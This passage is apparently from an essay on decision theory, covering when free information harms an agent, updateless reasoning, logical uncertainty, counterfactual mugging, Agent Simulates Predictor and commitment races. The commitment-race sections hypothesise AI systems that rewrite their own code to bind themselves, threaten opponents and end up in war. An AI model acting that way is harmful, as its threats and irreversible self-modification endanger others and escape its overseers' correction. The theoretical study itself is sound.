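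A policy of punishing can also save money even if each punishment loses money. Suppose a company loses $1,000 whenever an outsider reads its secret formula, and it spends $10,000 on each lawsuit against a reader and recovers nothing. If it never sues, 50 people a year read the formula, which costs it $50,000. If it always sues, only two people do, which costs it $22,000 including the lawsuits, so the policy saves it $28,000 a year. A company that chose its policies updatelessly would sue, and by the standard that Yudkowsky himself recommends, it wouldn't be acting perversely.

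Potential readers might refuse to give in, as they would to blackmail. If all 50 would read the formula regardless of lawsuits, suing would cost the company $550,000 a year, and a company that foresaw this would stop suing. One reader acting alone could achieve this only if the company predicted her behavior separately. The smuggler, by contrast, silences the witness to protect himself, and would do so even if it discouraged nobody else from looking. His likely response is closer to a warning than a threat, and being known to ignore it wouldn't help the witness.

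Yudkowsky and Soares consider only fair problems, which lets them set aside cases such as a predictor who rewards exactly those people who always choose the alphabetically first option. But the smuggler doesn't care how the witness makes decisions. If she chose to look, she could have avoided the danger by looking away. If she happened to be facing him, neither strategic ignorance nor a better decision theory could have helped her.

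### When nobody is predicting anything

Knowledge can also do harm when nobody else responds to it. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld give the example of a theatre-goer who would pay her taxi driver not to reveal the ending of the play. She wants to be surprised, and isn't worried about what she will do with the information. Once she knows the ending, no policy for acting on it can give her that surprise.

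If the evening is worth 100 to the theatergoer without the spoiler and 40 with it, she loses 60 by hearing the ending, whatever policy she follows afterwards. The argument against staying ignorant fails here because ignoring the information isn't as good as not having it. Waiting for the play to reveal the ending is just a way of staying ignorant while it matters. A policy of never paying for silence could help if the driver would spoil the play only to get paid, because a driver who knew about it would gain nothing by threatening to talk. It couldn't protect her from a driver who simply likes to chat.

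An option can be a similar burden. Ribbonfarm reports Velleman's view that some terminally ill people want to remain alive without having to choose to. Once they have the option of dying, staying alive becomes a choice they must take responsibility for. A settled policy of choosing life doesn't remove this burden, because having to choose at all troubles them.

A policy can help when the harm comes from misleading evidence. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das argues that free evidence can harm even an agent who conditionalizes correctly. In one of his examples, someone is 99 per cent confident that a wall is red and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is white but lit with red light. It will look red to her either way. If evidence can be false, as some philosophers think, her evidence is that the wall is red even if it is white, so conditionalizing makes her certain that it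 is red whatever its colour.

Suppose she can then take a bet that pays $1 if the wall is red and costs her $200 if it is white. Before looking, she would decline because its expected value is −$1.01. After looking, she is certain to accept, so by her earlier probabilities the free evidence is worth −$1.01. An updateless agent would follow the policy of declining however the wall looks and lose nothing.

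An agent may also worry that she will misinterpret accurate evidence. Neth describes Ann, who knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. The tosses are independent, so she should decline the bet however the first one lands. But she thinks there is some probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, which would make her 90 per cent confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then take the bet, which loses 50 cents on average by her present probabilities. If she sees the first toss before deciding, her expected loss is ε/2 dollars, so she would rather not see it.

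In Neth's second example, the first toss is useful because the coin may be biased, and Ann thinks that the second toss will match the first with probability 2/3. A small bet wins or loses $1, while a large one wins $2 or loses $10. Without seeing the first toss, her expected gain from a small bet is zero. If she sees it and updates correctly, she makes a small bet that the second toss will match and expects to win 1/3 of a dollar. If she overreacts and becomes 90 per cent confident of a match, she makes the large bet, which loses $2 on average by her present probabilities. If she overreacts with probability ε, seeing the toss is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars, which is negative when ε is above 1/7.

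Ann may update perfectly every time, but she refuses the information because she isn't certain that she will. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this. People can have strokes or other malfunctions, and psychologists have found that they often depart from the rules of probability. Neth adds that AI agents, like any physical system, can malfunction too. Someone can also sincerely plan to update correctly and still doubt that she will, just as she can plan to run a 10-kilometer race without being sure of finishing it.

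Neth proves that *any* positive probability of failing to conditionalize makes free information harmful for some possible choice. The proof assumes that Ann's errors don't systematically lead her toward the truth, and that prizes can be of any size within a range. It works by finding a bet that looks good only to someone who has made the error. In the first example, a bet that wins $1 or loses $2 is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 2/3. Ann's correct probability is 1/2 and her mistaken one is 9/10, so she accepts the bet only if she has made the error. Under the first assumption, doubts about updating can never make information more valuable.

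An updateless Ann would be much safer. In the second example, the best policy is to make a small bet on whichever side comes up first. This is worth 1/3 of a dollar even if seeing the toss makes her very overconfident, because the policy doesn't use her new probabilities. But her reasons to doubt her updating are also reasons to doubt that she will follow the policy. If she thinks she will abandon it for the large bet with probability δ, Neth's formula applies with δ in place of ε, and she should avoid looking if δ is above 1/7. A policy helps her to the extent that she can follow it more reliably than she can update, which may be the case if she can write it down and carry it out without further thought.

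An FDT agent who doubts that she will keep reasoning correctly after learning something may prefer not to learn it, even if nobody else is involved. This limits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents never assign negative value to information. Neth similarly argues that supporters of standard expected-utility theory can't reject rival theories just for recommending ignorance, because their own theory sometimes recommends it too.

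Blind grading is one of Neth's practical examples. A teacher who knows that an essay is by a student who did well on the last one may give that fact too much weight. Someone following a written rule about which bet to make can see whether they are obeying it, but a teacher who adopts a policy of ignoring names may be unable to tell whether a name she has read has influenced her. Covering the name therefore protects her better than resolving to ignore it.

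## When thinking is itself a way of learning

An agent who works things out for herself may be unable to avoid a harmful fact the way a teacher avoids bias by covering the name on an essay before reading it. The reasoning that reveals the fact may be the same reasoning the agent needs to choose a good policy. The argument against staying ignorant assumes that she can choose her policy without first using the information, which is easy only if she can do all her thinking before she sees it.

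### Uncertainty about what one could calculate

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that computation alone could settle. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduces the idea by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes the answer, so finding it requires no observation. Someone who can't do the calculation might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this. It assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what an agent knows, as if she had already finished all the reasoning she could ever do and had nothing left to learn by thinking.

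*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives an example of what this misses. A safe holds a secret number from 1 to 1,000, which is worth $1,000,000 to an agent who learns it. The combination has 40 binary digits, and she can find out the first 20. Those digits contain no information about the secret number, so the usual calculation gives them no value. But knowing them cuts the number of combinations she might have to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. At a thousand tries a second, she would need at most 18 minutes instead of up to 35 years.

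Halpern and colleagues let the agent choose a computer program and count the effort of running it against her. She may be unsure what the program will output or how long it will take, so their model includes states of the world that contradict mathematics, such as one in which 91 is prime. She has to choose the program before she knows its input. If she could choose afterwards, the best program for testing whether a number is prime would be one that printed the right answer without checking anything. Their agent therefore selects a policy before she learns, and the policy governs how she will think.

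If we treat calculation as a kind of observation, it also has a value of information. Ignoring the effort of calculating, this value is usually positive, but a predictor can make it negative.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Vladimir Nesov replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit. If it is even, he asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, he gives her $1,000, provided she would have paid if told it was even. (Nesov uses the 10,000th digit and a reward of $10,000.) She also needs assurance that he didn't pick this digit because he knew it was even. He could, for example, choose the digit by asking her for a random number before explaining the game.

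An agent who has not calculated the digit thinks it is equally likely to be odd or even, so paying is worth $450 to her, as it was with the coin. The two games differ once she knows the answer. After a coin has landed heads, she can still describe the case in which it landed tails without contradiction, so she can keep giving it a probability of one half when she compares policies. But if she has proved that the trillionth digit is even, "the digit is odd" contradicts arithmetic that she accepts. Anything follows from a contradiction, so she can prove both that a payer would get $1,000 in that case and that a payer would get nothing.

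She may remember that she used to give a probability of one half to the digit being odd, but she can't compare policies using that number alone. She would also need the rest of her old beliefs, including what she then expected to happen if the digit was odd, and she would have to reason from them without using the proof she has since found. A computer program that had saved a complete copy of its earlier state could do this. An agent without such a copy may no longer be able to recover its uncertain prior.

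An agent that has saved copies of its earlier beliefs still has to decide which copy to use. With a coin toss, it can use its beliefs from just before the toss, but during a calculation its beliefs are slightly different after a second, a minute and an hour. A perfect reasoner would have given the true answer probability 1 from the start, so by her prior, paying would just lose $100. Whether an updateless agent should pay therefore depends on how much thinking went into its prior.

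A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* objects that the game may not be well defined. Suppose the agent always checks the digit before she pays. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what she would have done if she had checked it and found it even, but anyone who checked correctly would have found it odd. The game is well defined if the predictor only has to work out what she would do if *told* that the digit was even, because he can run her decision procedure on that message.

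If he also lets the simulated agent check the digit, calculating it helps her. Her best policy is to refuse if she calculates that the digit is even and pay if she calculates that it is odd. When the digit is even, she keeps her $100. When it is odd, the simulated agent discovers this and pays, so the real one collects $1,000. This policy is worth $500, $50 more than always paying. So calculating the digit harms her only if the predictor can ask what she would do in a case her calculation would rule out.

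There is also an argument that she should pay even after doing the calculation. Suppose a weak program that can't compute the digit has to write a stronger program to play the game for it. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written in 2013 after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the weak program should write one that pays, because by the weak program's probabilities, a policy of paying is an even bet that wins $1,000 or loses $100. This holds even if it is as obvious to the strong program that the digit is even as that 1 = 1. The notes suggest that the right decision theory would avoid calculating certain things and would instead use a "logical prior" inherited from creators who couldn't calculate them. It would still calculate the digit for an ordinary bet.

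Refusing to calculate is another case of strategic ignorance, and it may not be necessary in this game. If the weak program has already written the instruction to pay, the strong program can compute the digit and still pay. It needs to avoid the calculation only if it still has to choose its own policy and would let the result influence that choice.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent calculates the prediction itself, unlike the digit of pi, which gives her no information about how the predictor thinks. Gary Drescher described the problem, and Vladimir Slepnev set it out in 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*. It is Newcomb's problem with a powerful agent and a much weaker predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, so he relies on a general understanding of her decision theory and of how much she can compute. She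 uses UDT and can simulate him completely.

The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether he has put the million in the opaque box. She deduces this without assuming anything about her own choice, so she stays certain of it whether she supposes she takes one box or both, and taking both looks $1,000 better. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without following the details of her simulation, so he leaves the box empty and she gets $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate him would have to treat his forecast as depending on her choice. She would take one box, he would foresee that too, and she would get $1,000,000, so the stronger agent loses $999,000 by having more computing power.

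This is surprising because a UDT agent does well when she can *see* the million. She can leave what she sees out of her prior, but she can't avoid all logical deduction, because she needs it to work out what each policy would lead to. Once she has deduced the prediction, it becomes part of how she judges her policies.

The axioms a program reasons from can matter as well as its computing power. In some formal versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor are both programs that search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the usual and much stronger axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. If the predictor uses Peano arithmetic and the agent uses ZFC, the agent can prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box if and only if it does, so it takes one box and gets the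 million.

Suppose instead that the predictor uses ZFC but searches only for short proofs, while the agent uses Peano arithmetic and has time for much longer ones. The agent can find out what the predictor does by tracing every step of its program, but it can't prove that the predictor's axioms are reliable. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. That may be reasonable for an agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor, but it is still worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would get it nothing and can't prove that it would get the million.

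Nesov suggested that the agent might decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor could follow its reasoning. Once the agent has settled on one box, it can safely run the simulation and find that the predictor has filled the box. It loses the million only if it lets the result decide how many boxes to take.

### The exchange between Soto and Yudkowsky

Martín Soto, who had worked with Abram Demski on updateless reasoning about logic, argued in 2024 that learning involves a basic trade-off. Someone who learns the trillionth digit of pi may understand mathematics better and handle many situations she can't yet foresee. But if she lets her decisions depend on the digit, she can no longer count on acting as she would have wanted before she knew it, so she loses the benefit of paying in the digit version of counterfactual mugging. Soto said the same trade-off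 applies to every other piece of information, including whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize updatelessness in this description, because an updateless agent responds to a new fact as her past self would have wanted. He thinks that, punishers aside, she should never have to stay ignorant.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn new facts, and restated the trade-off as whether to let a future action depend on a fact. If it does, the agent can respond well in some situations, but people can exploit her in others. He said that no rule for choosing which facts to use works for every set of beliefs. Updateless agents with different priors will decide differently, and they have to decide before they know whether their decisions are compatible.

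An example shows how much of the original trade-off remains. Suppose an agent will face one of two situations, each equally likely. In one, a predictor offers her the game with the digit. In the other, a quiz host offers her $200 for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even. She can calculate the digit for free.

| What she does | Expected payoff in the game | Expected payoff in the quiz | Average |
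|---|---|---|---|
| never calculates the digit, and pays if asked | $450 | $100 | $275 |
| calculates it and uses it everywhere | $0 | $200 | $100 |
| first commits to paying in the game, then calculates it for the quiz | $450 | $200 | $325 |

The policy in the last row gets the full benefit of both. This is Yudkowsky's point, and he is right about any agent who can list the situations she might face and choose a policy for them before she calculates. Soto also grants that if she could predict exactly how knowing the digit would help or hurt, she could make the right commitment for each case. But suppose she knows the digit and somebody offers her a deal she never considered. She has to decide whether it is more like the game or the quiz, and if the digit influences her answer, she may reject a deal she would have accepted before she learned the digit.

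Yudkowsky has therefore shown that knowledge does no harm to an agent who already has the right policy and follows it, but not how an agent with limited computing power can find that policy without first doing some of the reasoning the policy is meant to control. Soto has shown that an updateless agent's protection is only as good as the beliefs she had when she chose her policy, and that she has to choose when to stop thinking and settle on one. He has not shown that she must stay ignorant of anything.

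### Learning everything and ignoring some of it

One commenter proposed that an agent should learn everything, then act on a fact when that helps and act as if she didn't know it when that helps more. Soto replied that this leads to a regress, because whatever procedure the agent uses to decide which facts to ignore will itself depend on the facts.

If she knows that the digit is even and the predictor asks for $100, she can ask herself whether it would help to use the digit here. It would by her present beliefs, because refusing saves her $100, but not by her old beliefs, because a policy of refusing gives up $450. A second procedure that checked the first would also have to use one set of beliefs or the other, and so would a third. She therefore can't wait until she has seen all the facts to choose which beliefs to judge by. She can still filter facts, since a filter that always uses her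 old beliefs will lead her to pay. The agent in the last row of the table chose her policy without the digit and then used the digit to win the quiz, so Soto goes too far in saying that an agent whose filter doesn't depend on the information isn't using it in any way.

She could also calculate a fact, use it and immediately forget it. Soto suggests this for someone who knows that only a quiz host will ever ask her about the digit. This works only if she knows in advance which uses are safe and also forgets anything that would reveal the answer, such as having won the quiz by saying "even". Forgetting doesn't help an agent who updates on everything, because she learns again that the digit is even when the predictor asks her for $100. It does help an agent who can keep her old probabilities after being told a fact but not after proving it herself.

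The same commenter suggested designing software that information can't harm. A separate program, or *sandbox*, would do the dangerous thinking and pass on only what was safe. If the main program calculated that a piece of information would have negative value, it could find the situation where it would misuse the information and correct its policy there. Soto thinks these designs face the same regress, though they might work for particular priors.

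A sandbox can also leak information by withholding an answer. Suppose it reports the digit only when the digit is odd, since that does no harm. The main program can then infer from a missing report that the digit is even. To prevent this, the sandbox has to withhold the digit whether it is odd or even, so its designers need to know in advance that the question is dangerous. If they know that, they could just as well write a policy for the question.

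### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Another commenter suggested that an agent could use everything she calculates but still judge her policies by the probabilities she had before her observations. She would never have a reason to think less clearly, and she would still take one box when she saw the million. In the game with the digit, she would refuse to pay if she had calculated that the digit was even, but the commenter accepted this loss because such games are probably rare.

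The agent would also lose the million in Agent Simulates Predictor, where she calculates the prediction instead of seeing it. Before the predictor made his forecast, she would pay up to $999,000 for a visibly slower computer. So under this proposal she can safely make observations, but she still has a reason to avoid some calculations.

Soto doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between calculation and observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's criticism of the distinction between truths of logic and truths of fact. An agent who reads the trillionth digit on a calculator's screen has both made an observation and learned the result of a calculation. If she treats it as an observation, she pays the predictor, though she would have refused if she had done the calculation in her head. The commenter replied that the line is clear for an agent with a defined prior over possible universes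 and a defined channel through which observations arrive. That seems right for a simple program, but it is less clear for one that hands most of its calculations to other machines and reads the results.

The extent of the proposal's drawbacks depends on how often people make agreements about things they could calculate. Suppose two mining companies own neighboring plots and share complete survey data. A long calculation will show which plot holds ore worth $10 million, and each company would rather have $5 million for certain than an even chance of $10 million. Before the calculation, both want an agreement to split the ore. Afterwards, the owner of the ore has no reason to sign. Companies that update on their calculations must therefore sign before calculating, or they lose the insurance. Companies that instead follow a policy of sharing, and can predict each other well enough, can do the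 calculation at any time and still share.

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* raises a similar question about two parties who are building an AI together. They could agree now on how much weight it should give each party's preferences, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know the relevant logical facts. They could let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more. Or they could bargain as if they knew even less than they do, as the mining companies would if they had already done the calculation and still wanted to share the risk. But who gets what depends on what they pretend not to know, so each party will prefer a version that favors itself.

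### A small computation that directs a larger one

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, from 2017, Demski proposes that an agent should choose its policy after a little thinking and then carry it out with the results of much more. He uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It works like a market in which traders bet on the statements, with prices that no trader of limited computing power can keep exploiting. The agent runs this market briefly and uses the early prices to choose a policy π:

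π* = the policy π with the highest expected utility according to the early prices.

The agent then runs the market for much longer and takes the action that π* assigns to the later prices. The policy can depend on the later results in any way, but they don't affect which policy the agent chose.

This agent pays in the game with the digit, as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it does well if the early stage is short enough for the predictor to simulate. The predictor can then work out which policy the agent will choose, so the agent chooses one that takes a single box. If the predictor fills the box whenever the agent's chance of taking a single box is at least 95 per cent, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes up to 5 per cent of the time, which earns it up to $1,000,050 on average.

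Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it doesn't say how early to choose a policy. If the agent chooses too late, it already knows the fact its policy should have covered. If it chooses too early, the prices are still erratic and it may commit to something foolish. Choosing earlier lets it pay in games that depend on easier-to-calculate digits, but it also has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

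It also fails a problem called Troll Bridge. Demski's agent sometimes tries a random action to learn what happens. A troll will blow up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it on one of these random trials. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing is bad. It would then cross only at random, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would indeed be bad. By Löb's theorem, roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing is bad and stays off a bridge it could have crossed safely. Choosing earlier only delays this, because the early stage gets longer over time and is eventually long enough for the agent to find the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and one commenter doubted it.

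Soto thinks the general problem of when to choose can't be solved. An agent may choose too early, having updated on too little, or too late, having updated on too much. To be sure of the right moment, it would already have to know which facts were worth learning, and finding that out would take a good deal of learning. Adding stages between the early and late computations doesn't remove the difficulty. Soto suggests that the small computation keep learning too, but much more slowly than the large one. The agent would then pay in games like counterfactual mugging for a long time, though it might eventually stop. His argument rules out a method that works for every prior, but not methods that work well in the situations agents actually meet. He mentions unpublished results suggesting that updateless policies can be fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run, provided that not too many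 facts are harmful to learn.

More recent work deals with parts of the problem. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast episode, Caspar Oesterheld discusses programs that play games by simulating each other. A simple one cooperates outright, say, 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of them meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The rest copy it, so both players cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier for two identical agents, each gets 2. A program that always defected against the simulating program would get 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average. The simulating program can safely find out what its opponent will do because its programmer chose the rule for responding before the game.

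*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that selects policies from a list, including in problems like Newcomb's. At each step, the agent calculates how each policy would do in the worst environment its beliefs allow, picks the best policy, and draws an action from it. The environment receives the policy as well as the action, so a predictor can respond to the policy directly. The agent then updates on what it observes. This makes policy selection practical when the list is short and the new information comes from outside the agent. The method doesn't settle how early an agent should choose a policy when the new information comes from its own calculations.

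London and Mohseni study how an agent can estimate the value of thinking further about her options before she knows what she will find. In their model, she splits an option into more specific versions. Someone considering a trip, for example, might start to distinguish going by train from going by car. A condition on her beliefs links how much she values the trip now to how much she expects to value the versions later. If she faced a predictor, she would also have to estimate how her discoveries would change his forecast.

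That estimate is easy for a digit of pi, because she can compare almost any policies without knowing the digit and can put off calculating it until she has chosen. It is much harder to put off predicting what other agents will do, because she can't tell how good a policy is without some idea of how they would respond to it. The more carefully she works out their responses, the more she learns about what they have already decided.

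## Committing before knowing enough

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gets 0, a driver who swerves while the other keeps going gets −1, and both get −10 if they crash. If one driver throws her steering wheel out the window, the other does best to swerve. But this works only if he sees her do it before he throws out his own.

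Drivers who reason this way want to commit early, when they have had little time to think about what could go wrong. But the argument against staying ignorant assumes that an agent's prior covers the possibilities that matter, which is least likely when she is in a hurry.

### Why thinking about an opponent can look costly

In a *commitment race*, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences are prone to such races. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do.

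"First" here refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, not to clock time, because each agent yields to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. An AI that can work out what another AI will do learns about the other's commitments just by thinking, so thinking can leave it worse off.

Suppose Alice believes there is a probability c that Bob has already committed to daring, which means driving straight on. If he hasn't, he will predict how she decides and choose his best response. If she commits to daring without finding out what he has done, she crashes with probability c and he swerves otherwise, so her expected payoff is −10c. If she finds out first, and he foresees that she will yield to any commitment she discovers, he will commit to daring and she will get −1. The information is therefore worth 10c − 1 to her. At c = 0.05 that is −0.5, so she would prefer not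 to find out.

If Bob thinks the same way about Alice, they both commit and crash. This would be rare if they judged each other accurately. Suppose the drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves if both look first. In equilibrium, each driver commits without looking one time in 19, and they crash about once in 361 meetings. The greater danger is that they misjudge each other, and the pressure to commit quickly makes this more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case risks from advanced AI, lists a 2026 post under *Research* that argues it is a confusion to assume that bargainers play an equilibrium at all.

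In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AIs think briefly about bargaining and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If the AIs have 100 units of a resource to divide and the second has no use for more than 50, the Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, two thirds of the most each could have gained. If each AI adopted the standard that favors it, their demands would total 117 units.

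Kokotajlo writes that going updateless is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once", so agents may also rush to do it. If Alice learns before settling on a prior that Bob is committed to daring, her prior includes that fact and she swerves, because every policy she considers has to deal with it. If she chooses her policy first, she can then learn anything about him without yielding, but she has to choose it while she knows little about him. Because of the race, she still has a reason to stay ignorant until she has chosen a policy, and updatelessness removes that reason only afterwards.

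Kokotajlo considers the objection that no capable AI would make such foolish commitments. He replies that all the agents would be better off if everyone thought for longer, but each one gains by committing before the others. Threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today, but an AI might be able to bind itself just by changing its code, and might be harder to retaliate against. He is not certain that the problem is big, and does not claim that disaster is the default outcome. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

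### Chicken with a predictor who may be crazy

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses a version of Chicken to show what happens when an updateless agent's prior leaves something out. A predictor who can perfectly predict Alice's whole policy moves first, and Alice sees his move before she makes her own. A *normal* predictor chooses his best move given her policy, while a *crazy* predictor dares regardless of her policy.

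If the predictor swerves, Alice should dare. What remains is how she should respond if he dares.

| Alice's policy if the predictor dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| dare | he swerves, she gets 0 | they crash, she gets −10 | −10p |
| swerve | he dares, she gets −1 | he dares, she gets −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better if p, her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, is above 1/10. Similarly, a blackmail target should pay if enough blackmailers threaten regardless.

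At p = 0.05, an updateless Alice dares even after seeing the predictor dare. She then knows that he is crazy, because a normal predictor would have swerved, and she still dares and crashes. She accepts the crash because her policy has an expected value of −0.5 under her prior, compared with −1 for swerving. An EDT agent would swerve after seeing the predictor dare, so normal predictors would dare too, and the agent would get −1 every time. As with the transparent boxes, a blindfold would help the EDT agent but not an updateless Alice.

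"Crazy" predictors can be rational. They might want a crash for its own sake, or they might have committed because of a fairness principle Alice has never heard of. A normal driver who committed before learning anything about Alice would behave the same way.

### When Alice has never thought of crazy predictors

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, rather than having assigned them a low probability. She expects any predictor to foresee that she will always dare, and to swerve. Then she sees one dare, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy. This is *awareness growth*, which means conceiving of a possibility one had never thought of and so had assigned no probability. Conditionalizing can't help her, because if she was certain that every predictor was normal, her probability for a crazy one stays at zero whatever she observes. She needs a new prior that includes both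 kinds.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and sticks to her policy. This keeps her consistent, but if the predictor is crazy, she crashes because of something she failed to think of earlier. She may also discover a rule that forbids the action her policy assigns, and then she has to find some other way to choose.

An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what prior she should have started with if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now. Of the policies consistent with what she has already done, she then follows the one that would have been best by that prior. Macé and colleagues call this *ex-ante optimal* open-minded updatelessness. Unlike an agent who updates in the ordinary way, she does not treat the predictor's daring as evidence that he is crazy. If she decides that she should originally have given crazy predictors a probability of 0.05, she still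 dares. If she decides on 0.5, perhaps because she has no reason to favor either kind of predictor, she swerves.

But a normal predictor can foresee this too. If he swerves, Alice never thinks of crazy predictors, and she dares. If he dares, he makes her think of them, and she swerves. He therefore dares, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Alice is *exploitable*, in Macé and colleagues' terms, because her opponent does best by making her aware of something that leads her to prefer a policy that does worse against him than her old one would have.

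The third kind of agent, called *unexploitable* open-minded, revises her policy when her awareness grows, unless doing so would make her exploitable. If she discovers a forgotten rule midway through a board game, and no opponent gains from her discovery, she takes the rule into account. In Chicken, she behaves exactly like a closed-minded agent.

| Alice | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if half are crazy |
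|---|---|---|---|
| closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| ex-ante optimal open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| unexploitable open-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |

When a predictor dares, Alice has no response that is both optimal by her new prior and unexploitable. If she would swerve, both normal and crazy predictors dare, so she can't tell them apart and has to respond to both the same way. Swerving is best by her new prior, but only daring would stop a normal predictor from exploiting her. If the new prior put the probability of a crazy predictor below 1/10, there would be no conflict, because daring would also be optimal.

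The conflict is less sharp if Alice can randomize. Suppose a normal predictor's payoffs mirror hers, and he can predict her probabilities but not the outcome of a random draw. If she dares slightly more than 10 per cent of the time when she sees him dare, he does better to swerve. She then gets 0 against normal predictors and about −1.9 against crazy ones. If half of predictors are crazy, she averages about −0.95, slightly better than if she always swerved, and nobody exploits her. But if her prior probability that a predictor is crazy is above about 0.53, always swerving is best by that prior and the conflict returns.

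Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version and think the other version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. That seems right when crazy predictors are common, since an agent who refuses to be exploited ends up in conflict with all of them. But they allow that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to make herself closed-minded. A closed-minded policy can take less computation, and it can be easier for others to simulate, which makes it more effective as a commitment. An agent who closes her mind for that reason is again trying to commit before others do.

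### Opponents who choose what Alice becomes aware of

In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness does not end the commitment race. If agents revise their priors whenever someone does something they had never imagined, others can influence them by committing to bizarre strategies. Once Alice learns of such a strategy, her revised prior includes it, and the best policy under that prior may be to give in. Someone could threaten her for this reason.

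The authors answered that an Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have wanted to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of this too. Making her aware of these predictors therefore leaves her no worse off than if she had always been fully aware. Opponents gain an incentive to tell her only about things she would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo asked why this was any better than being exploitable in the ordinary way, like someone known to give in to threats. He granted that a reconstructed prior is probably harder to change than ordinary beliefs, because a strategy that the prior already includes does not change it.

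Whether Macé and colleagues' answer works depends on how Alice sets her new prior. Suppose 2 per cent of predictors are crazy. If she had known this from the start, she would have chosen to dare and expected −0.2. But if one daring predictor startles her into treating the two kinds as equally likely, she swerves and gets −1. The predictor has then made her aware of a possibility and also led her to give it 25 times the weight it deserves. Macé and colleagues leave open how to set priors. They discuss one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, under which an agent who thinks of something new keeps the ratios between her old probabilities. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, which Alice needs to know to make her choice.

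Another critic suggested that she reserve some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of. If she reserved 15 per cent and assumed that daring would lead to a crash in those cases, she would plan to swerve from the start, because swerving would give her −1 and daring an expected −1.5. The authors agreed that this kind of caution could prevent some bad commitments. But normal predictors would then dare, and the caution still doesn't settle what she should do once she thinks of crazy predictors in particular.

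Kokotajlo also doubted that an agent can reconstruct a prior that leaves out her observations but keeps everything she has worked out by reasoning, since her reasoning about opponents may start a race of its own. The reply to this was that any theory that needs a prior over logical facts has the same problem. That is true, but it means open-mindedness can't protect an agent who learns about her opponents by thinking.

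### Letting old facts into the prior

Abram Demski gives a different reason to revise the prior in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines counterfactual mugging repeated every week, always with the same coin toss. If the coin landed one way, the predictor asks the agent for $100 each week. If it landed the other way, the predictor pays her $10,000 each week, provided she would have paid in the first case. A UDT agent who pays once should pay forever, because the comparison is the same every week. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000 for an outcome that never occurred, and Demski suspects that many readers will have started to doubt that she should continue.

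He argues that UDT can keep an agent from learning what kind of world she lives in. She needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior includes strange worlds, such as one where lizards reward anyone whose policy everywhere else is to update. Suppose she thinks she has a one in a thousand chance of ending up among lizards who would pay her $1 million for refusing counterfactual muggings on Earth. By her prior, refusing is then worth $1,000, while paying in a single game with a $1,000 prize is worth only about $450. So she will keep refusing, however long she lives on Earth without meeting a lizard.

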